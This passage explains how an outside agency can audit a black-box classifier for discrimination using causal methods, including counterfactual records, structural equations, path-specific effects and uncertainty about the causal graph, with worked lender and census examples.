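Without exemptions, counterfactual fairness comes close to requiring equal rates of favourable predictions for all groups. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, shows that every counterfactually fair algorithm has equal rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal rates counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. Kusner and colleagues had taken the middle position that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates if the record determines the person's remainder exactly, but not in general.

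### Equations that data cannot confirm

The graph shows which variables to recompute, but the auditor needs the structural equations to calculate their new values. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) lists three assumptions that researchers commonly make about these equations: there are no hidden common causes, the graph has no cycles, and each equation has additive noise, meaning that the remainder is added to the effect of the known causes. None is strictly necessary, but additive noise makes the first step easy because the auditor can find the remainder by subtraction, as in Bob's case.

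Subtraction does not work for categories, because many values of the remainder fit the same category. Someone recorded only as having a degree may have barely qualified or qualified easily. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025, revised 2026), a method for testing whether a model still depends on a feature it was supposed to forget, draws several compatible values and averages the model's outputs.

A more basic problem is that different equations can fit the same data but produce different counterfactual records, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Kusner and colleagues call structural equations "in general unfalsifiable", even if experimenters could set every variable. They recommend treating the untestable parts of a model as provisional conjectures.

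### Where an outside auditor could find the equations

Querying the classifier will not reveal the equations, because its answers show how education affects a prediction, not how race affects education. An agency without the company's training data needs another source for the equations.

One possibility is a survey of a similar population. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to test two ordinary models that predict first-year grades, one that uses race and sex and one that does not. They assumed that college grades, entrance exam scores and first-year grades all depend on race, sex and the student's unobserved knowledge, and that knowledge does not depend on race or sex. After fitting equations based on these assumptions, they generated data with the students' real race and sex, and again with different values. Changing race shifted both models'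 predictions, though less for the model that did not use race or sex. Changing sex barely shifted them, because the fitted effects of sex on college grades and exam scores were tiny. Kusner and colleagues refitted the models to the generated data, whereas an auditor has to query one finished classifier.

Sometimes the company computes one input from another, as when it derives commuting distance from a home address. Mazhar and Galhotra note that the data-preparation software then contains the relationship between the two inputs. An agency could use that relationship if the law required the company to disclose it, as Chockler and Halpern propose for banks.

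Published averages can also help to estimate the equations. If nationality shares no causes with income, average incomes of 0.7 for locals and 0.5 for immigrants give the 0.2 in Bob's equation. However, the same averages fit an equation in which being local multiplies income by 1.4. Bob would then earn 0.9 ÷ 1.4 = 0.64 as an immigrant, not 0.7, so a classifier that flags incomes below 0.65 would flag him under this equation but not under the original one. Unlike the averages, individual records could help to decide between the two equations, because multiplication would spread out the incomes of locals more than those of immigrants.

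The agency's own test records are a poor source for fitting the equations. If people complain because they were refused despite being well qualified, black complainants will be better educated than black applicants in general. Equations fitted to their records would then understate the effect of race on education.

### Equations from the wrong population

Data from a different population cause errors even when the equation has the right form. Suppose a national survey estimates that being local raises income by 0.2, but in the city where the authority uses the classifier it raises income by only 0.1. Bob's income as an immigrant should be 0.8, but an auditor using the national figure would send a record with 0.7. If the classifier flags incomes below 0.75, the audit would report discrimination against immigrants that Bob would not have faced. If the effect were larger in the city than nationally,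 the audit could miss a real case.

Two populations can differ because of who gets into the data. A survey of people with jobs leaves out those employers turned away. If immigrants need better qualifications to get hired, those in the survey will have unusually high remainders, and the income gap will be smaller than the true effect of nationality. This is the same error as in the earlier example of degrees and talent.

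Mazhar and Galhotra also warn about combinations of facts that are rare in the fitting data. If the survey includes almost no immigrants with doctorates, the fitted equation has to extrapolate to estimate such a person's salary. The classifier's answer may then show little more than how it handles an unusual input.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, remove every input that the protected attribute affects and query the classifier on what remains, which avoids the equations. In their example, a married man with a doctorate has a 60% chance of a loan. To test what would happen if he were divorced, they change his marital status, drop his income and work experience, and keep his gender, degree and test score. The chance is still 60%, so the classifier passes for this man.

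This method needs only a graph and a classifier that accepts incomplete records, but the company's salary program does not accept them. The comparison is also uneven, since the answer might change just because the second record contains less information. Removing the same inputs from both records would fix that, but in the agency's graph, testing for race would mean removing both education and suburb, leaving only age.

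### An audit that learns the equations from data

Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, propose learning the equations with a variational autoencoder. In this kind of neural network, an encoder summarises each record in a few hidden variables, and a decoder rebuilds the record from them. Helwegen and colleagues arrange the decoder to follow a causal graph and treat the hidden variables as the person's unobserved characteristics.

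The auditor rebuilds each record twice, once with the person's own protected attribute and once with the other value, then sends both versions to the black-box model. The difference between the two sets of predictions gives a score, and a lower score means a fairer model. Unlike the simpler methods, this one allows a hidden cause to affect several inputs and the outcome at once, as long as that cause is unrelated to the protected attribute. It still needs a correct graph and hidden variables that capture the hidden causes well. Helwegen and colleagues acknowledge that the technique offers only limited guarantees of finding the true effects.

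In a simulation, they generated data in which the protected attribute influenced two of three inputs, and audited three models.

| Model under audit | Score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression with the protected attribute held constant | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.92 |

Holding the attribute constant lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.45, as Helwegen and colleagues expected, but not to zero, because the attribute still affected the other inputs. This is weak support for the method, since the paper reports only that the two scores came out in the expected order. Helwegen and colleagues had written the equations that generated the data, so they could have computed the true counterfactual records and checked whether both scores were correct.

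The method failed a basic check on real data. Helwegen and colleagues had 94,274 records of Dutch welfare recipients, half of whom the authorities had found to be receiving benefits unlawfully. The models under audit predicted unlawful receipt with 67% accuracy from the real records. The logistic regression reached 57% from the rebuilt records and the random forest 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Helwegen and colleagues therefore declined to interpret the fairness scores.

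The failure is informative because few auditors will have better data. Statistics Netherlands had combined tax, police, debt and municipal records for a large share of the country's welfare recipients. An agency that tried the method with a public survey should run a similar check first. It could do this without knowing the outcomes, by comparing the classifier's outputs for each original record and for the version rebuilt with the same protected attribute. If those outputs differ widely, differences between the outputs for the two rebuilt versions mean little.

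### How much the recomputing matters

Mazhar and Galhotra compare the two kinds of query most clearly, in their work on machine unlearning, in which a company updates a trained model so that certain information no longer influences it. They test whether a model has stopped depending on a feature by changing the feature and comparing the predictions, either with all other inputs fixed or after recomputing everything the feature affects.

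They tested this on simulated data from two standard causal networks, for car insurance and patient monitoring. For each network, they retrained 15 models without the feature. Changing only the feature detected no influence in any of the 30 models. Also recomputing everything the feature affects detected influence in all 30, and raised no false alarms on models that used neither the feature nor anything it affects. On average, the retrained models kept 84% of the feature's original influence in the insurance network and 93% in the medical one.

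On US census data, the researchers estimate that 94% of the influence of sex on predicted income remained after they removed the sex column, partly because another column records whether someone is a husband or a wife. Nobody knows the correct figure for real data, and their estimate assumes a particular causal order of the variables. The estimate also includes influence through education and working hours, which a regulator might permit.

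Errors in the equations had a limited effect on detection. If a model ignores both the feature and everything downstream of it, the auditor sends it the same inputs twice and gets the same answer, however bad the equations are. When Mazhar and Galhotra fitted straight-line equations to curved relationships, they still ranked models by remaining influence with one mistake in 30 comparisons, but their estimates of that influence were four to five times further off than with a more flexible method. A wrong arrow did more damage. When they added a false arrow from the feature to an input that the clean models used, the test wrongly flagged 93% of those models in one network and 80% in the other.

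Xu and colleagues object that counterfactuals demand more causal knowledge than the agency has, and they raise the same objection to measures based on particular causal paths. But an auditor doesn't need the full causal model to detect that race influences a classifier through other inputs. Mazhar and Galhotra use only the variables downstream of the feature and the direct causes of those variables, with rough equations. However, they fit the equations to individual records from the population, which the agency doesn't have. The objection also holds for a verdict on one complainant, because whether the label changes can depend on the exact values in the counterfactual record.

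### Whether race can be changed at all

Some critics think that better data would not help, because the question is confused. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is not the effect of changing a person's race while the rest of the person stays the same. On this view, poorer schools, lower pay and suspicion from the police are part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society, rather than effects of race as a separate trait. Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu have suggested that diagrams of what makes up a social category may suit the problem better than diagrams of what it causes.

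Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, develop the objection by asking what the analyst changes. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, they doubt that anyone can change it for one person in isolation. They conclude that the method may only make sense if race is a biological attribute, a view they call scientifically outdated.

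Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this by treating "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers who put different names on identical job applications change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart are not persuaded, because people also disagree about what the perception of race consists of.

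Alvarez and Ruggieri agree with the critics that race and gender are social constructs but draw the opposite conclusion about counterfactuals. They distinguish between changing only the attribute and also changing whatever has to change with it. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Their equations give her male counterpart a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They argue that the critics' objection applies to the attribute-flip test, which leaves out the social effects of gender, but not to a method that models them.

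This answers one part of the objection. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as keeping a person's other features the same, but Kusner and colleagues keep only those that the protected attribute does not affect. The reply does not address the claim that low pay is part of what gender is, since it still treats gender and salary as separate things, with an arrow from one to the other. It also assumes that something about the woman would have been the same if she had been a man. If her society shaped her ambitions and career choice because she was a woman, it is unclear what would have stayed the same.

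The reply also doesn't explain how to decide which facts should change and by how much, a question Kasirzadeh and Smart raise themselves. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that the causal model has no ground truth and represents a view the people involved have agreed on. The bank and the applicant are unlikely to agree on 50,796, and a different figure could reverse the verdict.

An agency can avoid part of this dispute by reporting only that the bank rejects this applicant but would accept someone with the salary and balance that the agency's equations assign to a comparable man. Anyone with access to the classifier can check both decisions. The dispute is then about whether the equations describe a fair comparison, and the agency does not have to claim to know who she would have been.

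## Measuring the effect on a whole group

An agency may also need a single figure for everyone the company scores, such as how many percentage points the protected attribute, A, adds to the rate of favourable predictions. To calculate it, the auditor sorts the classifier's other inputs into confounders, Z, which are related to A but not affected by it, and mediators, W, which A may affect. Plečko and Bareinboim call a graph with these groups the standard fairness model. The auditor doesn't need to know the arrows inside either group, but has to assume that no hidden cause links the mediators to A or to the confounders.

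An input's role in the causal graph can change when the auditor studies the prediction Ŷ instead of the outcome Y. For example, suburb is a collider between race and salary but a mediator between race and the predicted salary.

### Four effects and one formula

Four quantities describe how A is related to the predictions:

- The **total effect** is the change in the rate of favourable predictions if everyone had A = 1 instead of A = 0 and the mediators changed accordingly.
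- The **direct effect** is the change if everyone had A = 1 but kept the mediators they would have had with A = 0.
- The **indirect effect** is the further change when the mediators also move to the values they would have with A = 1.
- The **spurious effect** is the part of the observed gap between the groups that comes from confounders.

In the direct effect used here, the mediators vary from person to person as they naturally would, whereas the controlled direct effect fixes them at one chosen value.

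If no hidden causes interfere, the auditor can calculate the rate for each value of A:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ f(a, z, w) × P(w | a, z) × P(z)

The sum runs over all values of z and w. The first factor is the classifier's answer, the second is how common the mediator values w are among people with a and z, and the third is how common z is in the population.

Queries give f exactly, even for combinations of inputs that nobody in the population has. The auditor therefore has to estimate only the two population terms, whereas an analyst who studies Y has to estimate all three. Queries also remove a source of bias, because the auditor sets every input the classifier uses. In the earlier example, hidden talent affected both degrees and salaries, which made employers seem to favour black graduates. Hidden talent cannot distort f in the same way.

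### A lender with one mediator

Suppose a lender's classifier returns a probability of approval. Let A be 1 for applicants without a disability and 0 for disabled applicants, and let W be 1 for applicants with a full-time job. Suppose both groups have the same age distribution, so there is no confounder.

| Applicants | Approval with a full-time job | Approval without one | Share with a full-time job |
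|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled (A = 1) | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Disabled (A = 0) | 80% | 40% | 30% |

The approval rates are:

- Not disabled: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70
- Disabled: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

The total effect is 0.18, or 18 percentage points. To find the direct effect, the auditor enters "not disabled" for everyone but keeps the disabled applicants' employment rate of 30%. The approval rate is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, so the direct effect is 0.55 − 0.52 = 0.03. The remaining 0.15 is the indirect effect through employment.

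An attribute-flip test on this model would measure a difference of 10 points for every applicant with a full-time job and none for anyone else. The average over a file of test records could be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, depending on the share of people with full-time jobs. The test cannot detect the 15 points that run through employment. If the lender approved everyone with a probability of at least 50%, the flip test would find no changed decisions, even though the lender would approve 60% of non-disabled applicants and 30% of disabled ones.

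The split between direct and indirect effects depends on the order of the changes. If the auditor changes employment first, the indirect effect is 12 points and the direct effect is 6. The direct effect is 3 points larger in this order because the classifier favours non-disabled people only if they have jobs, so those 3 points appear only when both disability and employment differ. An auditor who calculated both effects from the A = 0 starting point would get a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of 12, which add up to 15 instead of 18. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives the identity that avoids this problem: the total effect equals the direct effect of moving from 0 to 1, minus the indirect effect of moving back from 1 to 0.

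These definitions seem to require knowing which disabled applicants would have had jobs if they were not disabled. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), which studies credit denials, also defines "interventional" effects that avoid this. They use mediator values drawn at random from each group's distribution instead of the values each person would have had. In the lender example, these effects are the same 3 and 15 points.

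### Where the population figures come from

The agency can estimate the population terms from test records only if those records represent the people the company scores. Suppose most of the disabled people who complain to the agency expected approval, and 60% of those who complain have full-time jobs. Although every query would be correct, the agency would use the wrong employment rate and calculate an approval rate of 64% for disabled applicants and a total effect of 6 points instead of 18.

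*PopResume* shows how an outside auditor can build a population from public statistics, without any employer's data. It takes gender, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, estimates work experience from a second survey, and adds names from government records. The researchers turned these profiles into 60,800 résumés for five occupations and had eight AI models score them.

The method has weaknesses for an audit of race. It assumes that a first name depends only on gender and age, so the résumés cannot reflect that some first names are more common among black people. The survey sample also includes only people with jobs.

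### Splitting the observed gap

Now suppose that the lender's classifier lowers the approval rate by 20 points for applicants over 50, who make up 30% of non-disabled applicants and 60% of disabled ones. Age does not affect employment in this example. The approval rates fall to 64% and 40%, so the observed gap is 24 points. The total effect of disability is still 18 points, and the other 6 are spurious because they come from the difference in age.

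Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, derive a general formula for this split, the causal explanation formula. Applied to a classifier, with the A = 0 group as the starting point, it has three parts:

- Direct: Σ [f(1, z, w) − f(0, z, w)] × P(w | A = 0, z) × P(z | A = 0)
- Indirect: Σ f(1, z, w) × [P(w | A = 1, z) − P(w | A = 0, z)] × P(z | A = 0)
- Spurious: Σ f(1, z, w) × P(w | A = 1, z) × [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)]

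The first line changes the value of A that the classifier reads, the second changes the mediators, and the third changes the confounders. The intermediate terms cancel when the auditor adds the lines, which leaves the observed gap. For the lender, the parts are 3, 15 and 6 points, which add up to 24. Zhang and Bareinboim write the last two parts with the opposite sign, but the calculation is the same.

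In the direct part, the product of the two population terms is the share of the A = 0 group with each combination of inputs. The direct effect is therefore the average flip-test difference across that group, regardless of which inputs are mediators and which are confounders. An auditor with a representative sample of disabled applicants could calculate it without a causal graph. The graph is needed only to divide the rest of the gap into indirect and spurious effects.

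Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious effect with a company that hires only people with higher education. In their imaginary society, education makes people less religious, and the company hires every non-believer and no believers. Religion has no direct or indirect effect on hiring, so the entire 100-point gap in hiring rates is spurious. Taken literally, the example contains no believers with higher education, so an auditor could not learn from past decisions how the company would treat one. An auditor who can query a hiring program can test this by sending it such a record.

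Equal rates for two groups do not rule out large effects either. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the observed gap was less than 1 point, although the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points in opposite directions. They present this as a test of a black-box system, but the calculation used 5,000 sampled records of a kind the agency doesn't have.

Zhang and Bareinboim treat spurious effects as a form of discrimination, but Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, argue that an audit should not count them. Under the EU's race directive, a neutral practice can be indirect discrimination even if people's origin did not cause the facts it relies on, so an audit that discarded spurious effects could miss such discrimination. Reporting all three parts lets the regulator decide whether to count spurious effects.

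Later work uses this decomposition. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) looks for bounds on the same effects when the data cannot determine them exactly.

### Which paths count as discrimination

The variables the regulator permits the lender to use determine how much of the total effect counts as discrimination. If employment is permitted, only the direct effect of 3 points counts, which is below a 5-point threshold. Otherwise, all 18 points count.

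A model usually has several mediators, and the regulator may permit only some of them. A path-specific effect is the effect of A along chosen paths while the other paths behave as if A had not changed. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) uses the example of a bank in which race affects loans directly and also through ZIP code and income. The bank can justify using income but not ZIP code. To measure the effect through ZIP code, the analyst gives black applicants the ZIP codes they would have had if they were white. Their incomes and the race the bank sees stay the same.

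The two forbidden effects do not necessarily add up to their combined effect, for the same reason that 3 and 12 did not add up to 18. This problem also arises when *PopResume* separates the effect through education and experience from the effect through names and addresses. It calculates each effect in both possible orders and averages the results, so the two parts always add up to the whole indirect effect.

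Some path-specific effects are impossible to calculate even with unlimited data. Suppose race affects education, which affects the prediction both directly and through suburb, and the regulator forbids only the path race → education → suburb → prediction. To isolate that path, an analyst would have to work out a black applicant's suburb from the education she would have had if she were white, but give the classifier her actual education. No record shows both values for one person. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that a path-specific effect can be calculated from observed data if and only if it involves no such conflict. More queries to the classifier would not help, because the missing information is about people.

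Analysts can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. In the Adult census data, Zhang and colleagues found that sex had a direct effect on income of 2.5 points and an effect of 17.5 points through paths that include marital status. With a threshold of 5 points, there is no direct discrimination, but there is substantial indirect discrimination if the regulator does not permit marital status. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* attributes about 16 points of a 19-point income gap between the sexes in the same data to the direct effect. The analyses probably differ in their graphs and in the variables they include.

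Both results concern recorded incomes, Y. For Y, the "direct" effect includes every route the analyst has not listed. The direct effect on Ŷ is more reliable because it covers only the classifier's use of the A field, which an auditor can check by querying the classifier.

Measuring the effect in the training data can't replace measuring it in the classifier's predictions. Zhang and colleagues used an earlier method to remove discrimination from the Adult data, which brought the indirect effect in the training data down to 5 points. They then trained two classifiers on the modified data. The indirect effect was almost 17 points in those classifiers' predictions for people outside the training data.

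### Effects that cancel within the group

A classifier can use A even when the direct effect of A is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, but 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half the applicants are young, so the direct effect of gender over the whole population is zero.

Their framework sets three requirements for a useful set of measures. The measures must add up to the observed gap, each must be zero whenever its type of path is absent, and together they should miss as little discrimination as possible. As a test of direct discrimination, the total effect fails the second requirement, because an indirect path alone can make it non-zero. The population-wide direct effect meets that requirement, so a non-zero value proves that a direct path exists. But it can miss a lot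 of discrimination, as the startup example shows.

Measures for smaller groups miss less discrimination. Women applying to the startup are somewhat younger than men, so the direct effect among women is 3.6 points rather than zero. Within each age group, it is the full 20 points. If the auditor keeps dividing the groups until each contains a single combination of inputs, the direct effect on Ŷ in each group equals the flip-test result for that record. An agency that reports a group average should therefore also report flip-test results by age or another relevant characteristic.

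The same problem applies to indirect effects. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the 14-point gap in Berkeley admissions could arise without any direct effect, if men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments and those departments are 70 points more likely to admit an applicant (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). A direct preference of 14 points for men would produce the same gap, and so would a larger preference partly offset by department choices that favoured women.

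### Comparing the program with human decisions

The legal "but-for" test is whether a harm would have happened without a particular cause. In a discrimination case, the cause is normally the protected attribute. Binkyte and colleagues propose also asking whether the result would have been the same if the organisation had not used an algorithm.

Binkyte and colleagues argue that courts are already moving toward evidence about how systems perform in general because they cannot inspect them. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case about DNA-matching software, experts testified that reverse-engineering the program could take up to 8.5 years. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a tool that predicts reoffending, the defendant also sought access to a system's workings. According to Binkyte and colleagues, both courts relied on expert opinion about the systems' general reliability. Such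 opinion does not show how either system changed the decisions.

The proposed method compares the total effect of A on past human decisions, which serve as Y here, with its total effect on the algorithm's predictions, Ŷ. The comparison has seven possible results. The figures below are hypothetical percentage points in favour of one group.

| Category | Effect on human decisions | Effect on predictions |
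|---|---|---|
| Match | 18 | 18 |
| Amplification | 18 | 30 |
| Mitigation | 18 | 9 |
| Neutralisation | 18 | 0 |
| Reversal | 18 | −5 |
| Spurious disparity | 0 | 5 |
| No disparity | 0 | 0 |

"Spurious disparity" means a disparity that the algorithm introduced, not the spurious effect of confounders. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that a match points to the organisation's existing practices as the source of discrimination. Amplification or a new disparity would be a reason to examine how the company designed and used the model. A reversal or neutralisation could be a correction, but it could also hide a real social problem.

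The paper demonstrates the method with simulated hiring decisions in which A is political belief. The simulated employers hired 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives, a gap of 8.4 points. But the total effect of being liberal was to raise the chance of being hired by 2.7 points. Gains of 13.5 points through community service and 2.7 points through place of residence more than offset a direct penalty of 11.7 points. The paper attributes the observed gap to liberals' lower socioeconomic status.

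A simulation run as the paper describes could not produce these results. It would generate political belief and socioeconomic status independently, so status could not be a confounder, and the observed gap would equal the total effect apart from sampling error. The researchers presumably used code that differs from this description. The figures can still illustrate the categories, but they are not evidence that the method gives the right answer.

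### Problems with comparing totals

The simulation also shows that the total effect reveals little on its own. None of the four simulated algorithms used political belief as an input, so it could have no direct effect on their decisions. One algorithm had the same total effect as the human decisions, and Binkyte and colleagues classify it as a match that replicates existing disparities. But the totals were equal for different reasons, because the humans directly penalised liberals by 11.7 points and the algorithm did not. Another algorithm, which the paper calls fairer, relied mainly on community service and favoured liberals by 8.1 points. It is classified as amplification, the same category as a model that made discrimination worse.

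In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim instead compare the effects on Y and Ŷ path by path. They apply this to a commercial score that predicts reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Race had no statistically detectable direct effect on whether people reoffended but a significant direct effect on the score. The indirect effect was smaller for the score than for actual reoffending. Comparing total effects would combine these two differences, and one could hide the other.

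Plecko and Bareinboim also separate the effect of the model from the effect of its cut-off. For the lender with no difference in age, a cut-off of 50% raises the total effect from 18 to 30 points. The direct effect falls from 3 points to zero, while the effect through employment doubles from 15 to 30. This would count as amplification even if the lender's probabilities exactly matched past human approval rates. A regulator that permits the effect through employment therefore has to decide whether the cut-off may widen the difference. They call the rule "weak" business necessity if it may not and "strong" if it may.

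The total effect can change because the applicants have changed, even if the way decisions are made has not. Suppose human lenders used the same approval probabilities as the classifier, but the share of disabled applicants with full-time jobs has since risen from 30% to 45%. The approval rate for disabled applicants is now 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 58%, so the total effect is 12 points instead of 18. Comparing the two effects would wrongly suggest that the classifier mitigates discrimination, although it treats every applicant as the human lenders did. To avoid this, the auditor has to calculate the human lenders' effect and the classifier's effect for the same population.

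The result may also be of little use in determining whether the organisation broke the law. A classifier that reduces an unjustified effect from 18 points to 9 still disadvantages the same group. Matching past human decisions is no defence if those decisions were discriminatory. The comparison is more useful for working out who or what caused the harm, or whether withdrawing the algorithm would help.

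Sometimes no human decision is suitable for comparison with the classifier's output. A hiring program and a recruiter both choose whom to hire. But a reoffending score predicts behaviour, while a judge passes a sentence. The salary classifier has a similar problem, because the actual salary is not a human estimate of whether someone earns more than $50,000. Comparing the effects on Y and Ŷ would show whether the classifier exaggerates differences in pay, but not what an official would have predicted without it.

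An outside agency's main obstacle is getting the data. Binkyte and colleagues say that the method works for black-box models. An auditor can obtain the predictions without seeing inside the model, but the other half of the comparison requires records of past decisions with A, Z and W for each person. The proposed EU AI Liability Directive would have given victims a limited right to request evidence, but the EU withdrew it. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could authorise independent auditors to see the data in confidence. They also suggest using synthetic data based on published statistics, but concede that such data cannot establish the causal effects. Even with real records, the estimates would contain sampling error, so an auditor would have to decide how close two effects must be to count as a match.

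## When the graph is uncertain or causes are hidden

Most of the methods so far assume that the auditor's causal graph is correct. Checking the graph against data may not resolve doubts about it, because several graphs can fit the same data equally well and still lead to different verdicts.

Suppose a lender's classifier uses a single input, whether an applicant's last job was manual. It gives manual workers a 40% chance of approval and everyone else 80%. Among disabled applicants, 60% last had a manual job, compared with 30% of other applicants, so the average chances are 56% and 68%. By querying the classifier, the auditor can confirm that the type of job affects the prediction and that disability has no direct effect. But queries reveal nothing about the link between disability and the type of job, which could run either way:

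- disability → manual job → prediction, if disabled people have less choice of work
- disability ← manual job → prediction, if manual work injures people

Under the first graph, disability lowers the chance of approval by 12 percentage points, all of it through the job. Under the second, the job is a confounder and disability has no effect. A regulator that counts only causal effects, with a threshold of 5 points, would find discrimination only under the first graph.

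An auditor can't tell the two graphs apart from records of these three variables, however many records there are, because both graphs imply the same single independence, that disability and the prediction are unrelated among people with the same type of job. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. Colliders are easier to detect because they leave a different pattern of independences. To determine the direction of the other arrows, the auditor needs outside knowledge, such as the date each applicant became disabled.

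Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, found a similar reversal in court records from Broward County, Florida. They used several algorithms to learn graphs of how race, sex, age and prior convictions affect whether a convicted person commits another violent crime. They measured the effect of race through age and sex, which they treated as forbidden paths. With arrows from race to both age and sex, the effect was 9.6 points against non-white defendants. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed it to 6.4 points in their favour. Neither race nor age plausibly determines the other. Their association probably reflects who gets arrested and convicted, a form of selection that none of the graphs includes.

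Some algorithms can determine the direction of more arrows by assuming more about the data. LiNGAM, for example, assumes that relationships are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed. In a simulation with 100,000 records, it recovered the whole graph when those assumptions held but got the graph wrong when the noise was normally distributed. Three other algorithms left three of the seven arrows without a direction.

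### Asking experts or a language model

An agency without population data could ask experts for a graph instead. It can't examine every possible graph, because ten variables alone allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, according to Valério and colleagues. It can also use a language model to generate a graph from the variables' names. Binkyte and colleagues consider combining language models with statistical methods particularly promising.

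A graph can be mostly right and still miss the one arrow the verdict depends on. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for graphs of Alzheimer's disease and compared them with a reference graph of 19 arrows. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. They prompted the model in three ways, five times each, and 12 of the 15 graphs gave the wrong verdict on that effect. The prompting method with the most accurate graphs on average was wrong all five times. In four of those runs, its graph had no arrows out of sex, so the estimated effect was zero.

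The experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and examined only one pathway, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. But the problem applies to any source of graphs. An agency should check each arrow on the paths from the protected attribute to the prediction, and treat a missing arrow as a claim that needs support.

Expert and learned graphs can also give different estimates. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on records of 299 heart-failure patients. The direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 points under the expert's graph and +3.2 under a learned one, and the indirect effect also changed sign. But the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 points, so these reversals could easily be noise. The expert's graph also contained cycles, which the usual causal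 methods do not allow.

### Repeating the audit over many graphs

Valério and colleagues propose auditing a classifier against every graph that fits both the data and a stated set of constraints. The auditor might require that race come before education, for example, or forbid an arrow from salary to age. The method, counterfactual fairness with graph uncertainty, then has five steps:

1. Draw many new samples from the training data, with replacement, so that each contains some records several times and omits others.
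2. Run a graph-learning algorithm on each sample and list all the equivalent graphs that satisfy the constraints.
3. Score how much the graphs disagree.
4. Fit structural equations to each graph and use them to build a counterfactual record for each person.
5. Query the classifier on those records, calculate the switch rates for each graph, and report the average and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

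The score in step 3 is an entropy. For an arrow that appears in a share p of the graphs, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An arrow that appears in every graph scores 0, one that appears in 90% scores 0.47, and one that appears in half scores 1. The overall score is the average over all arrows that appear in at least one graph.

Valério and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated records with a protected attribute A and two other inputs, X₁ and X₂. They trained a logistic regression, a gradient-boosting model and a random forest on X₁ and X₂ alone, so an attribute-flip test would have found nothing. The table shows how much each person's score varied across graphs, on average. The last column gives the share of rejected people with A = 0 whom the gradient-boosting model would have accepted if A had been 1.

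| Constraints | Entropy | Score variance: logistic regression | Score variance: gradient boosting | Score variance: random forest | Switch rate and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.0126 | 0.0179 | 0.0277 | 21.0% (0–67.8%) |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.367 | 0.0006 | 0.0067 | 0.0183 | 59.5% (50.3–71.2%) |
| A comes first, plus a further restriction | 0.146 | 0.0005 | 0.0063 | 0.0166 | 58.8% (50.0–70.4%) |
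| No arrow A → X₂ | 0.833 | 0.0115 | 0.0163 | 0.0248 | 18.7% (0–64.4%) |
| No arrow A → X₁ | 0.535 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.3% (0–4.8%) |

The estimate depended mostly on knowing that A comes first. Without that constraint, the average rate was 21%, but few individual graphs had a rate near that. The average mixed graphs in which A affects the inputs, where the rate was around 60%, with graphs in which the arrows point towards A, where changing A has no effect. The interval covers a share of the graphs, which may not be equally likely, so it can't be read as a probability range for the true rate.

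In the last row of the table, the audit found almost no discrimination, with a narrow interval, although the correct rate was probably close to 60%. The researchers generated A by the equivalent of a coin toss, so nothing in the simulation causes it, and the numbers of graphs they report imply that the algorithm linked A directly to X₁. Forbidding A → X₁ therefore forced the algorithm to make X₁ a cause of A. A narrow interval shows that the permitted graphs give similar results, but those graphs can all share the same error.

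### Results on court and census records

Valério and colleagues then used the Broward County records to train the same three kinds of model to predict reoffending within two years, without using race. The audit assumed that race, age and sex come before criminal history and do not affect one another. Depending on the model, 26.5% to 42.2% of white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been black. Of black defendants predicted to reoffend, 28.2% to 39.1% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been white.

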